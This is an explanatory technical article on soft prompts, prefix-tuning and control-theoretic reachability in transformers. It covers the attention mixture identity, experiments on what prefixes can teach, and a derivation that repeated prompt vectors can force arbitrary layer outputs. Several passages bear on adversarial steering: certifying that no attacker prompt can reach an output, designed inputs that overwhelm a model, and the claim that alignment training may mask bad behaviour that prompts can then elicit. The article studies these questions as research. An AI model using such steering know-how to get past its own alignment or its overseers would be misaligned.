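# Can a Learned Prompt Steer a Transformer to an Arbitrary Output?

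## The question and the parts of a transformer it concerns

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a sequence of text fragments and computes a score for every fragment that could come next. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that define this computation. After training, the output can be changed by retraining the weights or by leaving them fixed and changing what comes before the input. A soft prompt is a very flexible way to change what comes before the input. It is a list of vectors that don't correspond to particular words, and an optimisation procedure adjusts them to get the desired output. The question is which outputs a soft prompt can force while the weights stay fixed.

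A suitable prompt usually exists for one target at one position, but a single prompt is more limited when it has to serve several inputs, each with its own arbitrary target. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of input–output pairs a prompt can make a transformer reproduce grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. For a pair of inputs to a one-layer transformer, they found that the reachable outputs form almost a hyperplane, a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the space of all outputs. Prompt length also limits how long an arbitrary output can be. According to *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026), the share of target sequences that some prompt can produce stays high up to a threshold length, which depends on the number of prompt vectors, and then falls exponentially.

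### From tokens to scores

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, its embedding ($d$ is 768 in BERT-base, a small older model). An input of $m$ tokens thus becomes a matrix with $m$ columns, $X = [x_1, \dots, x_m]$. A prompt of $k$ vectors is a matrix $P = [p_1, \dots, p_k]$ with columns of the same height, and the model works on the two side by side, $Z = [P, X]$. Information about word order can go into these columns too, so it needs no symbol of its own. (Many recent models instead rotate the queries and keys described below by an angle that depends on position, which the formulas here leave out.)

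The attention layer is where columns exchange information. For a query token, meaning the token at whose position one reads off the result, with column $x$, an attention layer with $h$ heads computes

$$\mathrm{Att}(x, Z) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} W_O^i W_V^i Z \;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left((W_K^i Z)^\top W_Q^i x\right).$$

This is the form in Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, with the usual scaling factor folded into $W_K^i$. Within one head the steps are these:

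1. The matrix $W_Q$ turns the query token's column into a query, and $W_K$ turns every column $z_j$ of $Z$ into a key.
2. The dot product of the query with each key gives that column a score.
3. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which yields positive weights that add up to one.
4. The head takes the average of the values $W_V z_j$ with those weights, and $W_O$ maps the result back to $d$ dimensions.

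Suppose there are only two columns, with scores 0 and 1.1. Their exponentials are 1 and about 3, so the weights are 1/4 and 3/4. If the values are $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, the head's average is $(1, 3)$. The layer then adds the contributions of all its heads.

In models that generate text, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The prompt therefore influences every position of the input, but the input does not influence the prompt's columns.

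A full layer combines attention with a feed-forward block:

$$\mathcal{L}(Z) = \mathrm{MLP}\big(Z + \mathrm{Att}(Z, Z)\big), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(z) = z + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here $\mathrm{Att}(Z,Z)$ applies attention with each column in turn as the query, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. The feed-forward block transforms each column separately, so a prompt vector can affect other positions only through attention. The terms $Z$ and $z$ in the sums are residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. They restrict the prompt even at the first layer, because the query token's column $x$ stays in the sum whatever the prompt contains. To bring the sum to a target $t$, the prompt must make the attention output equal $t - x$.

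Both papers leave out normalisation, the component that rescales a column to a standard size. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) places it before each of the two blocks. Normalisation matters below for the question of how large a prompt vector may be.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the column at the last position by another matrix and adds a constant vector, which gives one score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model picks the token with the highest score, appends it to the input and runs again. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes layers and logits in much the same terms, but it treats the weights as what an engineer chooses and training as the control problem. In prompting, the weights are a fixed part of the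 system and only the prompt can be chosen.

### Soft prompts, text prompts and prefix-tuning

A text prompt (many papers call it a "hard prompt") consists of tokens from the vocabulary. Anyone can type one into a chat window, whereas a soft prompt requires access to the model's embeddings. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) reports a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens for the Falcon family of models, so the number of possible ten-token text prompts is finite, at about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$. Ten soft prompt vectors with $d = 768$ consist of 7,680 real numbers, each of which can vary continuously.

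Prefix-tuning inserts trainable vectors at every layer. According to *Progressive Cramming* (2026), Li and Liang introduced it in 2021 and matched full retraining on text-generation tasks while optimising only 0.1% of the parameters. Lester and colleagues then kept only the input-layer vectors and found that the remaining performance gap with full retraining closes as models grow.

Soft prompting and prefix-tuning differ from the second layer on. The prefix at a layer consists of the controllable vectors that precede the input there. With a soft prompt, the prefix at layer one can be chosen freely, but layer one computes the prefix at layer two from it. Prefix-tuning sets both directly.

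Every text prompt is also a soft prompt, since its tokens have embeddings. In a model that generates text from left to right, prefix-tuning can likewise imitate any soft prompt by copying the vectors it produces at each layer, because these do not depend on the input that follows. Anything proved impossible for the more flexible method is therefore impossible for the less flexible one. Wang and colleagues note that their limits on soft prompts apply to text prompts for this reason. Existence results do not carry over in the same direction, because a soft prompt that works may have no equivalent in words.

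### Reachable sets and controllability

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to bring a system, say an aircraft or a power grid, into a wanted state by a choice of inputs. Its basic notion here is the reachable set. Let $F$ stand for the value at some chosen place in the model and $\mathcal{P}_k$ for the allowed prompts of at most $k$ vectors. For a fixed model and input $X$, the reachable set is

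$$\mathcal{R}_k(X) = \{\, F([P, X]) : P \in \mathcal{P}_k \,\}.$$

A target is reachable if it belongs to this set. The system is controllable if, for every starting input, the set contains every possible target.

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, made an early attempt to apply these ideas to language models. A model that samples its next token can give every sequence some probability, which makes every sequence reachable in the plain sense. They therefore asked which sentences a model produces almost surely from some starting text. They also counted only "meaningful" sentences, defined as those that can be assembled from segments of text on the Internet. Within that set, they concluded that a well-trained chatbot is controllable. This conclusion depends on their postulate that the model's map from meanings to meanings is effectively one-to-one and covers all of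 them, which comes close to assuming that a prompt exists for each target. They also noted that gibberish input makes the reachable set unpredictable. This is a serious gap for the present question, because a soft prompt need not correspond to any text.

Bhargava and colleagues criticised the restriction for this sort of reason and kept meaningless strings in. They instead removed the randomness by assuming greedy decoding. In their formulation, the state of the system is the token sequence so far. At each step either the controller or the model appends one token, so the state keeps growing, unlike the state of an aircraft, which always has the same number of coordinates. An output is reachable if some prompt makes the model generate it. They rule out the trivial solution in which the controller writes the target itself.

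Full controllability in this sense is infeasible to check because it covers all token sequences, so Bhargava and colleagues added a statistical version. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a collection of input–target pairs if the probability that a randomly drawn pair has no working prompt of at most $k$ tokens is at most $\epsilon$. For example, with $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, at least 95% of the pairs have a working prompt of ten tokens or fewer. They then extended the definition of reachability to an attention layer's output vectors and proved a condition under which a target vector is unreachable.

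The framing has since spread. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompting as open-loop feedforward control, meaning that the controller commits to its input beforehand and cannot correct the model midway. It compares prompting with model editing, which changes the weights permanently, and with activation steering, which adds vectors to the internal states while the model runs. According to the survey, such interventions can currently steer a model but cannot guarantee control. Its open questions cover the same six topics that Bhargava and colleagues listed in 2023, including which parts of a transformer's internal space an input can control.

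A proof that no allowed prompt can produce a certain output would be especially useful for overseeing AI systems, because it would hold against every user and attacker who stays within the allowed prompts, including those who use methods nobody has thought of yet. A successful search shows only that one prompt works, and a failed search may just mean that the optimiser was not good enough. Sampling falls between proof and search in how much it can rule out. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) estimates reachable sets from randomly drawn prompts, with a stated level of confidence, and finds that models are seldom controllable even on simple tasks. Amo Alonso and Pavone suggest that regulators could adopt certificates of this kind. But the estimate covers only results that random prompts produce with at least some minimum probability, so only a proof can rule out rarer results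 that an attacker might find by deliberate search.

### Versions of the question

Results on this subject can seem contradictory when they concern different questions. It helps to settle the following points before applying any of the results to a given model.

A target is a vector of $d$ numbers at one position, or a matrix of $m$ such columns if it covers all $m$ input positions. The same prefix acts on every position. Bhargava and colleagues define reachability for an attention layer by the whole matrix, so the target is unreachable if any column cannot be reached, even if each of the others is easy to reach by itself.

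Then there is the number of inputs, where the order of the words "for every" and "there is" decides the matter. Controllability means that for every input there is a prompt that works, possibly a different one each time. Prompt tuning, as Wang and colleagues define it, looks for one prompt that works for every input in a dataset:

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell\big(g([P, X_j]),\, Y_j\big),$$

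where $g$ is the frozen model (read at the input positions), $Y_j$ the target for input $X_j$ and $\ell$ a measure of error. Suppose the model should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to another. Two prompts, one for each question, might be easy to find, and yet no single prompt need do both. A model can be fully controllable and still fail this test.

Whether a prompt can reach a target also depends on whether the match must be exact, especially for text prompts. There are only countably many text prompts but a continuum of possible vectors, so counting alone rules out nearly every exact vector target. Cheng and colleagues face the same problem with continuous measurements of a model's output, such as a formality score, so they accept any value within a margin of the target, for example 0.33 ± 0.05. Meyer and colleagues likewise extend their one-layer result to outputs that a prompt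 need only approximate.

A target that is unreachable with short prompt vectors may become reachable with long ones. The theorem of Bhargava and colleagues and the memory limit that Meyer and colleagues derive both assume an upper limit on the vectors' length. Text prompts always have such a limit, because a finite vocabulary has a longest embedding, but soft prompts have one only if someone imposes it. Normalisation reduces the advantage of long vectors, however. If the model rescales each column before attention, multiplying a prompt vector by a thousand leaves its key and value at the first layer practically unchanged. At later layers, the vector is so large that the corrections the blocks add to it mostly have little effect. A construction that needs enormous vectors in the simplified transformer of the formulas above may therefore have no equivalent in a real one.

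Finally, the target may be an internal value or the tokens that the model emits. To force a single token, a prompt only has to give that token the highest score, and 2.0 against 1.9 is enough. A region of final vectors meets this condition, so a proof that one vector inside the model is unreachable does not show that the token is unreachable. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* counts a sequence as accessible if greedy decoding from some soft prompt generates exactly that sequence. Each token must have the highest score at its own position, given all the earlier ones, so a target of $n$ tokens places $n$ conditions on the same prompt.

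## What a prefix can change in one attention head

An attention head returns a weighted average of values, and a prefix adds more values to that average. A few lines of algebra split the result into one part that comes from the input and another that comes from the prefix. Later sections build on this split.

### The mixture identity

Take one head and one query token with column $x$. Let $s_j = (W_K z_j)^\top W_Q x$ be the score of column $z_j$, and let $v_j = W_V z_j$ be its value. The matrix $W_O$ acts on the average afterwards and is linear, so it can stay out of the formulas. For any group $G$ of columns, define

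$$Z_G = \sum_{j \in G} e^{s_j}, \qquad S_G = \sum_{j \in G} e^{s_j} v_j .$$

The number $Z_G$ is the group's attention mass, while $Z$ without a subscript is still the matrix $[P, X]$. If the head attended only to this group, its output would be $S_G / Z_G$.

Both quantities are plain sums, so they add across groups. Let the input tokens have mass $Z_x$ and weighted sum $S_x$, and let the prefix have $Z_P$ and $S_P$. The head's output over both groups is then

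$$\frac{S_x + S_P}{Z_x + Z_P} = \frac{Z_x}{Z_x + Z_P} \cdot \frac{S_x}{Z_x} + \frac{Z_P}{Z_x + Z_P} \cdot \frac{S_P}{Z_P} = \lambda a + (1-\lambda)\, b .$$

Here $a = S_x/Z_x$ is the output without the prefix, $b = S_P/Z_P$ is the weighted average of the prefix's values, and $\lambda = Z_x/(Z_x + Z_P)$ is the input's share of the attention mass.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives the identity this way and credits it to *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021). Both papers use $\lambda$ for the prefix's share, which is $1-\lambda$ here.

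He et al. argue that prefix-tuning resembles an adapter, a small trainable network inside a frozen model. An adapter compresses a column to a few numbers, applies a nonlinear function and expands the result. The vector $b$ has the same form, with softmax as the nonlinear function and one intermediate number per prefix vector. A prefix of $k$ vectors therefore builds $b$ from the same $k$ value vectors at every query, just as a narrow adapter can only combine a few fixed directions. But an adapter adds its result to the unscaled original output, whereas a prefix also scales that output down by $\lambda$.

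The identity requires that the input tokens have the same scores and values with the prefix as without it. At the first layer, the only complication is position, since a prefix of $k$ vectors shifts the input $k$ positions later. In models that rotate queries and keys by position, scores depend on position only through the distances between tokens, so shifting all the input tokens equally leaves their scores unchanged. In a model that adds a learned vector for each absolute position, $a$ must be the output for the input at its shifted positions. Ignoring the shift can cause large errors. Li and colleagues converted a soft prompt into the equivalent vectors for every layer of a small three-layer model. The two versions agreed to within rounding error when the input kept its shifted positions, and differed by 1.3 when it did not.

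Some recent models also have attention sinks, learned terms that take up attention mass without contributing a value. The identity still holds if $Z_x$ includes the sink's mass and $a$ is computed with the sink in place.

### What the prefix controls at one query token

For a given query, a prefix affects the head only through $b$ and $Z_P$. A prefix of five hundred vectors has the same effect as a prefix of five if they have the same $b$ and $Z_P$. A single vector with value $b$ and score $\ln Z_P$ would also have this effect, provided the weights allow one vector to have that value and score.

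Prefix length starts to matter when the query changes. The prefix vectors then get new scores, so $Z_P$ changes, and $b$ may change too. A single vector gives the same $b$ at every query, because the average of one value is that value, but the head can weight several vectors differently for each query. A prompt needs this freedom when it has to work for several inputs, although the number of heads then also imposes a limit.

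The prefix has no influence on how the input tokens share their part of the attention. Without a prefix, input token $i$ has weight $e^{s_i}/Z_x$. With one, its weight is

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{Z_x + Z_P} = \lambda \cdot \frac{e^{s_i}}{Z_x},$$

so every input token's weight shrinks by the same factor. If one token had three times the weight of another, it still does. Retraining the model could change this ratio, because it changes $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and with them the scores.

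Exponentials are always positive, so $\lambda$ lies strictly between 0 and 1 for any finite prefix. The output therefore lies strictly between $a$ and $b$ on the line segment joining them (if they differ), and the input never drops out completely. Training also cannot start from a neutral prefix, because Li and colleagues prove that no prefix leaves the head's output unchanged for all inputs unless $W_O W_V = 0$, in which case the head contributes nothing anyway. LLaMA-Adapter, a related fine-tuning method, avoids this by computing $a$ and $b$ in two separate softmaxes, so the weights on the input tokens do not shrink. It returns $a + \tanh(g)\, b$, where $g$ is a trainable number that starts at zero, which makes the initial output $a$.

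### A worked example

We can use the two-column example from the previous section as the input. Its scores were 0 and 1.1, with exponentials 1 and about 3, and its values were $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. So $Z_x = 4$ and $a = (1, 3)$.

Now add one prefix vector with score 0 and value $(6, -2)$. Its mass is $Z_P = 1$, which gives $\lambda = 4/5$ and the output

$$0.8\,(1, 3) + 0.2\,(6, -2) = (2, 2).$$

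If the prefix contains the same vector ten times, $b$ is still $(6, -2)$, but $Z_P$ rises to 10 and $\lambda$ falls to $4/14$.

| Prefix | $Z_P$ | $\lambda$ | Weights on the two input tokens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.75 | $(1, 3)$ |
| One vector | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 and 0.60 | $(2, 2)$ |
| The same vector ten times | 10 | 0.286 | 0.071 and 0.214 | $(4.57, -0.57)$ |

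The weights on the input tokens keep their ratio of 1 to 3 throughout. The outputs all lie on the line from $(1, 3)$ to $(6, -2)$, and further copies would bring the output closer to $(6, -2)$ without reaching it. One vector with the same value and a score of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ would have the same effect as the ten copies. Repeating a vector can therefore substitute for raising its score, which is useful mainly when scores are limited.

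Suppose that at a different query token the two input tokens have exponentials 3 and 1, and the single prefix vector has exponential 4. Then $a = (3, 1)$, $\lambda = 1/2$ and the output is $(4.5, -0.5)$. The prefix vector moves the output towards the same point as before, but a larger fraction of the way. With a prefix of two different vectors, that point could also change with each query, and could be anywhere on the segment between their two values.

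### The prefix as a bias

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, a paper that first appeared in 2023, used the identity to argue that prefix-tuning is weaker than retraining the weights. For a prefix of one vector $p$, the head's output is

$$\lambda a + (1-\lambda)\, W_V\, p .$$

The vector $W_V p$ does not depend on the input, which only determines how much of the vector enters the mixture. For a prefix of $k$ vectors, the added part $(1-\lambda)b$ always lies in the span of $W_V p_1, \dots, W_V p_k$, which has at most $k$ dimensions. "When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?" concludes from this that a prefix can only bias the output of an attention head and cannot give it a new attention pattern. Soft prompts and text prompts face the same restriction at the first layer, since prefix-tuning can imitate both.

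The algebra was tested on the twelfth head of LLaMA's first layer, with a prefix of length one placed before that layer. After rescaling to sum to one, the attention over the input tokens matched the attention without a prefix. The head's outputs also matched the formula.

The bias that a prefix adds to a head's output varies in size with the query, unlike the constant that "bias" usually means in engineering. The original output shrinks at the same time, and with several prefix vectors the direction of the bias can vary too. How much the direction varies in a trained prefix has to be measured. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix for GPT-2 to classify emotions in text and recorded how the attention on the prefix was divided among the ten vectors. In the first layer the division was almost the same for every input, so the ten vectors acted almost like a single vector. In the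 third layer the shares of three vectors varied considerably.

They suspected that two requirements conflict, because the same vector has to attract attention through $W_K$ and set the direction through $W_V$. That explanation depends on the implementation, since the keys and values are separate trainable parameters in the version of prefix-tuning that He and colleagues describe, and the conflict does not arise there in this form.

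### Which tasks a prefix could teach

A limit on one head does not necessarily limit what a whole model can learn. To test whether the limit matters in practice, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on simple tasks, then tried to teach them other tasks by prefix-tuning. In several cases they also trained the weights for comparison, either by updating all of them or by using LoRA, which adds a trainable low-rank matrix to chosen weight matrices.

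| Model | Pretraining | Task for the prefix | Prefix vectors | Accuracy with prefix | Accuracy with trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | Sort ascending | Sort descending | 1 | 0% | 85% (all weights) |
| 1 layer, 4 heads | Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | Each of these four | 1 | 90–98% | Not given |
| 40 layers, 4 heads | The same four tasks | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 12 | 93% | Not given |
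| 40 layers, 4 heads | The same four tasks | Double histogram | 12 | 1% | 92% (LoRA, in a 4-layer model) |
| 4 layers, 4 heads | English words to German | English words to Spanish | 66 | 0.18% | 94.8% (LoRA) |

The sorting model was trained on sequences of ten digits from 0 to 7, each followed by the same digits in ascending order. It learned to attend to the smallest digits first and sorted 91% of sequences without error. Full retraining on descending order made it attend to the largest digits first. With the prefix, the head still attended to the smallest digits, as the identity requires. The output of such a head contains very little information about the largest digit, so adding a bias to that output can do little to put the largest digit first.

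The four-task model had no indication of which task to perform, so its task selection was roughly random and it scored 22–25% on each. One prefix vector was enough to select the task. In the deeper model, a prefix could also combine two learned tasks, sorting and adding 1, into a task that was not in the training data.

The double histogram task replaces each element of a sequence by the number of times its value occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. A transformer needs only two layers with two heads to solve it exactly. Yet on a four-layer model the prefix scored 0%, while LoRA with the same number of trainable parameters succeeded.

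The translation experiment used 4,921 English words and tested only memorisation, with no separate test set. The 0.18% is about ten words that are the same in both languages, such as "solar". LoRA had slightly fewer parameters than the prefix (66,780 against 67,584) and half the training steps. A shortage of parameters therefore cannot explain the prefix's failure in either comparison.

Neither the zeros from these failed searches nor the identity proves that no working prefix exists. The identity does not describe what the feed-forward blocks and later layers do with the bias. In some specially constructed transformers, a suitable prompt can even produce any function. The failures are still strong evidence about what ordinary training achieves in small models, especially where LoRA succeeded under the same conditions.

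In a larger set of runs, Petrov and colleagues varied the depth (4, 16 and 32 layers) and the prefix length (10, 50 and 100 vectors). No combination learned the double histogram after pretraining on the original four tasks. But with 100 prefix vectors, the two deeper models reached about 50% on a related task, which sets to zero every element that occurs fewer than $N$ times. That task also requires counting, and it is not a combination of the pretraining tasks. Petrov and colleagues conceded that compositionality may not fully explain which tasks a prefix can teach. Longer prefixes and deeper models sometimes did worse than shorter and shallower ones, which suggests that optimisation was part of the difficulty. The 32-layer results come from a single run each.

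### Why a bias can bring out a skill the model already has

A prefix cannot redirect the attention, yet it succeeded with the four-task model. Petrov and colleagues found that the model already had the necessary attention patterns. One of the four heads attended to large elements first, one to small elements first, and two went through the input in order. On their account, the attention layer works on all four tasks in parallel and places the results in different directions of the column at each position. The feed-forward block then outputs one of these results, and a bias along the right direction is enough to determine which one.

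They supported this by looking at the attention output at the last input position, where the model has to select a task. Without a prefix, the outputs for different inputs were scattered, with no visible relation to the task the model then performed. With a prefix, they formed a separate cluster for each task. The plot covers only two randomly chosen coordinates for ten sequences. It shows that the prefix moves the output to a task-specific place, as the identity would suggest, but it doesn't directly show a feed-forward block making a selection.

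The paper also draws a implication for safety from this account. If a prompt makes an aligned model behave badly, the behaviour was probably already in the model, and alignment training had masked it without removing it. This inference depends on the claim that prompts cannot teach new skills, and the evidence for that claim comes mostly from toy models.

### From the second layer on

A prefix leaves the ratios between the attention weights on input tokens unchanged within a layer, provided the layer receives the same columns as it would without the prefix. The second layer receives different columns because the prefix has already changed them in the first. So the claim that a prefix cannot change a model's attention pattern holds for the first layer but not for the whole network.

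Petrov and colleagues worked out the simplest case, with two attention layers of one head each, one prefix vector and no feed-forward blocks, residual connections or normalisation. Let $\mu = W_V p$. The first layer's output at position $i$ is $u_i = \lambda_i a_i + (1-\lambda_i)\mu$, where each position has its own $\lambda_i$. With $H = W_K^\top W_Q$ for the second layer, the score of token $j$ for query $i$ is

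$$u_j^\top H u_i = \lambda_i\lambda_j\, a_j^\top H a_i + \lambda_j(1-\lambda_i)\, a_j^\top H \mu + \lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\, \mu^\top H a_i + (1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\, \mu^\top H \mu .$$

The term $a_j^\top H a_i$ is the original score, now smaller. The term $a_j^\top H \mu$ depends on the content of token $j$, so the prefix can use this term to increase attention to some input tokens relative to others.

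Suppose every $\lambda$ is 0.8 and two tokens have original scores 1 and 2, so the second gets about 2.7 times the attention of the first. Let $a_j^\top H \mu$ be 10 for the first token and 0 for the second. Without the terms that are equal for both, their new scores are $0.64 + 1.6 = 2.24$ and $1.28$, so the first token now gets about 2.6 times the attention of the second.

The prefix cannot change $H$ in this setting. Apart from the factors $\lambda$, each term it adds depends on only one of the two tokens, whereas retraining can change how the score depends on the pair. This may be why the double histogram was so difficult, since each token must find others with the same value, which requires comparing pairs. With feed-forward blocks in between, the terms no longer separate so neatly, so the argument is plausible for deep models but unproven.

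Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute that fixed attention patterns explain the weakness of prefix-tuning in large models. When they measured attention patterns in deep language models, prefixes changed them considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more, but accuracy remained poor. The derivation above allows for this result. The table gives the accuracies they reported for 32-vector prefixes and for LoRA on three classification tasks.

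| Task | LLaMA2-7B, prefix | LLaMA2-7B, LoRA | Qwen2.5-3B, prefix | Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 5.6% | 36.2% | 21.2% | 26.8% |
| DBpedia | 61.3% | 90.1% | 82.0% | 89.5% |
| BigBench | 21.3% | 67.4% | 52.0% | 61.4% |

They blame the factor $\lambda$ instead. A prefix that is long relative to the input takes most of the attention mass and leaves little for the input, while a relatively short one has hardly any effect. The trade-off is real, but attention mass depends on the scores as well as length. When the input grows from 100 to 10,000 tokens of similar score, a prefix keeps its share if its own scores rise by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. The difficulty is that a trained prefix is fixed, while input lengths vary.

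Their remedy takes the prefix out of the softmax and replaces it with a trainable matrix, which raised LLaMA2-7B's BigBench score to 71.2%. This both removes the trade-off and makes the added term more flexible, so the result doesn't show which of the two caused the improvement. They trained on only one example per class, so the accuracies reflect how well each method learns from very little data.

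### How response tokens read a soft prompt

More recent results are much more favourable to prompts. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of public models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, from before and after reinforcement learning (RL), a training stage that rewards correct answers. They froze the earlier model in each pair and trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors on the later model's correct responses. The prompt recovered at least 90% of the improvement from RL in 22 of 23 settings, which covered mathematics, programming and multi-step software tasks. With Qwen3-32B, it raised the success rate on a benchmark of real software bugs from 24.9% to 45.7%, compared with 44.1% for the RL-trained model. On mathematics with a 20-billion-parameter model, the prompt recovered 96.1% of the gain, and a LoRA with 10% more parameters recovered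 95.7%.

These figures are somewhat inflated because Zhang and colleagues chose the best version of each prompt on the same benchmarks they report. The contrast with the toy experiments is still large. It fits Petrov and colleagues' account if RL mainly strengthens skills the earlier model already had, but the experiment does not test that assumption separately.

The same paper also analyzes how one of these prompts acts inside the model. A soft prompt can affect a response by two routes. The response tokens can attend to the prompt directly, so that $b$ enters their own mixtures. The question tokens can also attend to it, which changes their columns and therefore the $a$ that response tokens compute at later layers. To separate the routes, Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to the prompt for some of the tokens.

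The experiment used the mathematics prompt for the 20-billion-parameter model and 60 existing solutions, each cut to its first 4,096 response tokens. At every response token, it measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the RL-trained model, which is zero when the two sets are identical. The full prompt reduced the divergence from 0.213 to 0.032. When only response tokens could attend to the prompt, 80% of this reduction remained. When only input tokens could, 33% remained, and when the prompt was hidden from all tokens, about 1% remained. The two partial figures add up to more than 100%, so the routes overlap and the figures are not separate shares of the effect.

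With only response tokens attending to the prompt, Zhang and colleagues also replaced what each response token took from the prompt in the fifth layer with the average over all response tokens. If the prompt worked as a constant bias, adding roughly the same vector everywhere, this would have made little difference. Instead, the share of the effect that remained fell from 80% to 28%. Different response tokens evidently took different things from the same 256 vectors, unlike the nearly constant first-layer pattern in the GPT-2 prefix. These results come from a single soft prompt, have no confidence intervals, and measure closeness to another model's predictions, not the number of problems solved.

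## Testing one target at one position

A prefix acts on a head only through its average value $b$ and its attention mass $Z_P$. A target at one position is therefore reachable if the allowed prompt vectors can produce a suitable $b$ and $Z_P$ in every head at once. This is usually possible when the vectors can be any length. Limiting their length makes some targets unreachable, and a theorem by Bhargava and colleagues lets us identify some of these from the weights and the input.

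### Repeating one vector

The following argument is an original derivation from the mixture identity, not a published theorem. Take a layer with $h$ heads whose values have $d/h$ entries each. Stack the heads' value maps into one $d \times d$ matrix $V$, and place their output maps side by side in another, $O = [W_O^1, \dots, W_O^h]$. If $u$ is the stack of the head outputs $u_1, \dots, u_h$, the attention output is $Ou$. Suppose that $V$ is invertible, that $O$ has full rank and that prompt vectors can have any length. Then a prompt for the target $t$ can be built as follows:

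1. Solve $Ou = t$ for the head outputs $u$.
2. Set $p = V^{-1}u$. This one vector has the value $W_V^i p = u_i$ in every head $i$.
3. Fill the prompt with $N$ copies of $p$. If $p$ has the score $s_i$ in head $i$, and the input has the mass $Z_x^i$ and the output $a_i$ there, the head returns

$$\frac{Z_x^i a_i + N e^{s_i} u_i}{Z_x^i + N e^{s_i}} = u_i + \frac{Z_x^i}{Z_x^i + N e^{s_i}}\,(a_i - u_i).$$

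The last fraction goes to zero as $N$ grows, so each head's output tends to $u_i$ and the layer's attention output tends to $t$. If the target applies to the sum after the residual connection, $t - x$ replaces $t$.

Let $d = 2$, let $O$ be the identity, and suppose two heads have the value maps $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The target is $(10, -6)$, so $p = (10, -16)$. Without a prompt, the heads return 1 and 3, and the input has a mass of 4 in each head. Suppose the exponentiated score of $p$ is 1 in the first head and 0.1 in the second.

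| Copies of $p$ | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 7.43 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 9.65 | −3.43 |
| 1,000 | 9.96 | −5.65 |
| 10,000 | 10.00 | −5.96 |

The second head gives $p$ a tenth of the weight, so it needs ten times as many copies to get equally far. A head with a score of −20 would need hundreds of millions of times as many copies as a head with a score of 0. The argument therefore proves that a prompt exists, but not that it is short enough to be practical.

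The remaining error disappears if the values go slightly past the target. With 100 copies, values of 10.36 and −9.6 would give exactly $(10, -6)$ if the scores stayed the same. The scores change with $p$, but they stay within fixed limits among vectors close to $p$, so the necessary correction shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. For large enough $N$, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a vector whose values include exactly the correction its scores require. Under these assumptions, the reachable set is therefore the whole space.

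In a single head, raising a token's score can replace adding copies of it. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) studies when changing an existing token can replace adding a prompt token. Its construction uses a vector $z$ with $W_V z = 0$ and a nonzero score for the query. Adding a multiple of $z$ to a token changes the token's score but not its value. One head's value map has a large null space, so such a $z$ normally exists. But if the stacked map $V$ is invertible, no nonzero vector has value zero in all heads. The values of $p$ then determine its scores, and a single vector can gain mass in every head only if it is copied.

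An example from the same paper shows this conflict. A query attends to one fixed column, whose value is zero, and one freely chosen column $(x, y)$. The first head uses $x$ as the value and $y$ as the score, and the second head swaps them. Each head can return −0.42 by itself, but no choice of $(x, y)$ makes both do so, because a more negative value in one head lowers the attention to that column in the other. Two copies of $(-1, -1)$ do produce −0.42 in both heads. Here $O$ is the identity matrix. When Zhu and Zhu replaced it with a matrix that only adds the two heads together, a single column was enough, because an error in one head could cancel an error in the other.

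Position encodings do little to weaken the argument. Rotating keys by position gives each copy a different score, but it doesn't change a key's length, so the scores stay within fixed bounds while the values remain the same. The context window does cap $N$. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) proves a related result for a one-layer transformer: enough repetitions of a fixed string drive the output to a limit that the following text cannot change. With soft prompts, one can also choose that limit.

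### Normalisation and shared value maps

The assumption that fails in nearly every real model is unlimited length. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, state the limit that layer normalisation imposes. A column that leaves it has a length of at most

$$R = \|\gamma_{\text{norm}}\|_\infty \sqrt{d} + \|\beta_{\text{norm}}\|,$$

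where $\gamma_{\text{norm}}$ and $\beta_{\text{norm}}$ are the trained gain and bias of the normalisation. RMSNorm, the simpler version in many recent models, has a similar limit. With $d = 768$, a gain of 1 and no bias, $R$ is about 27.7.

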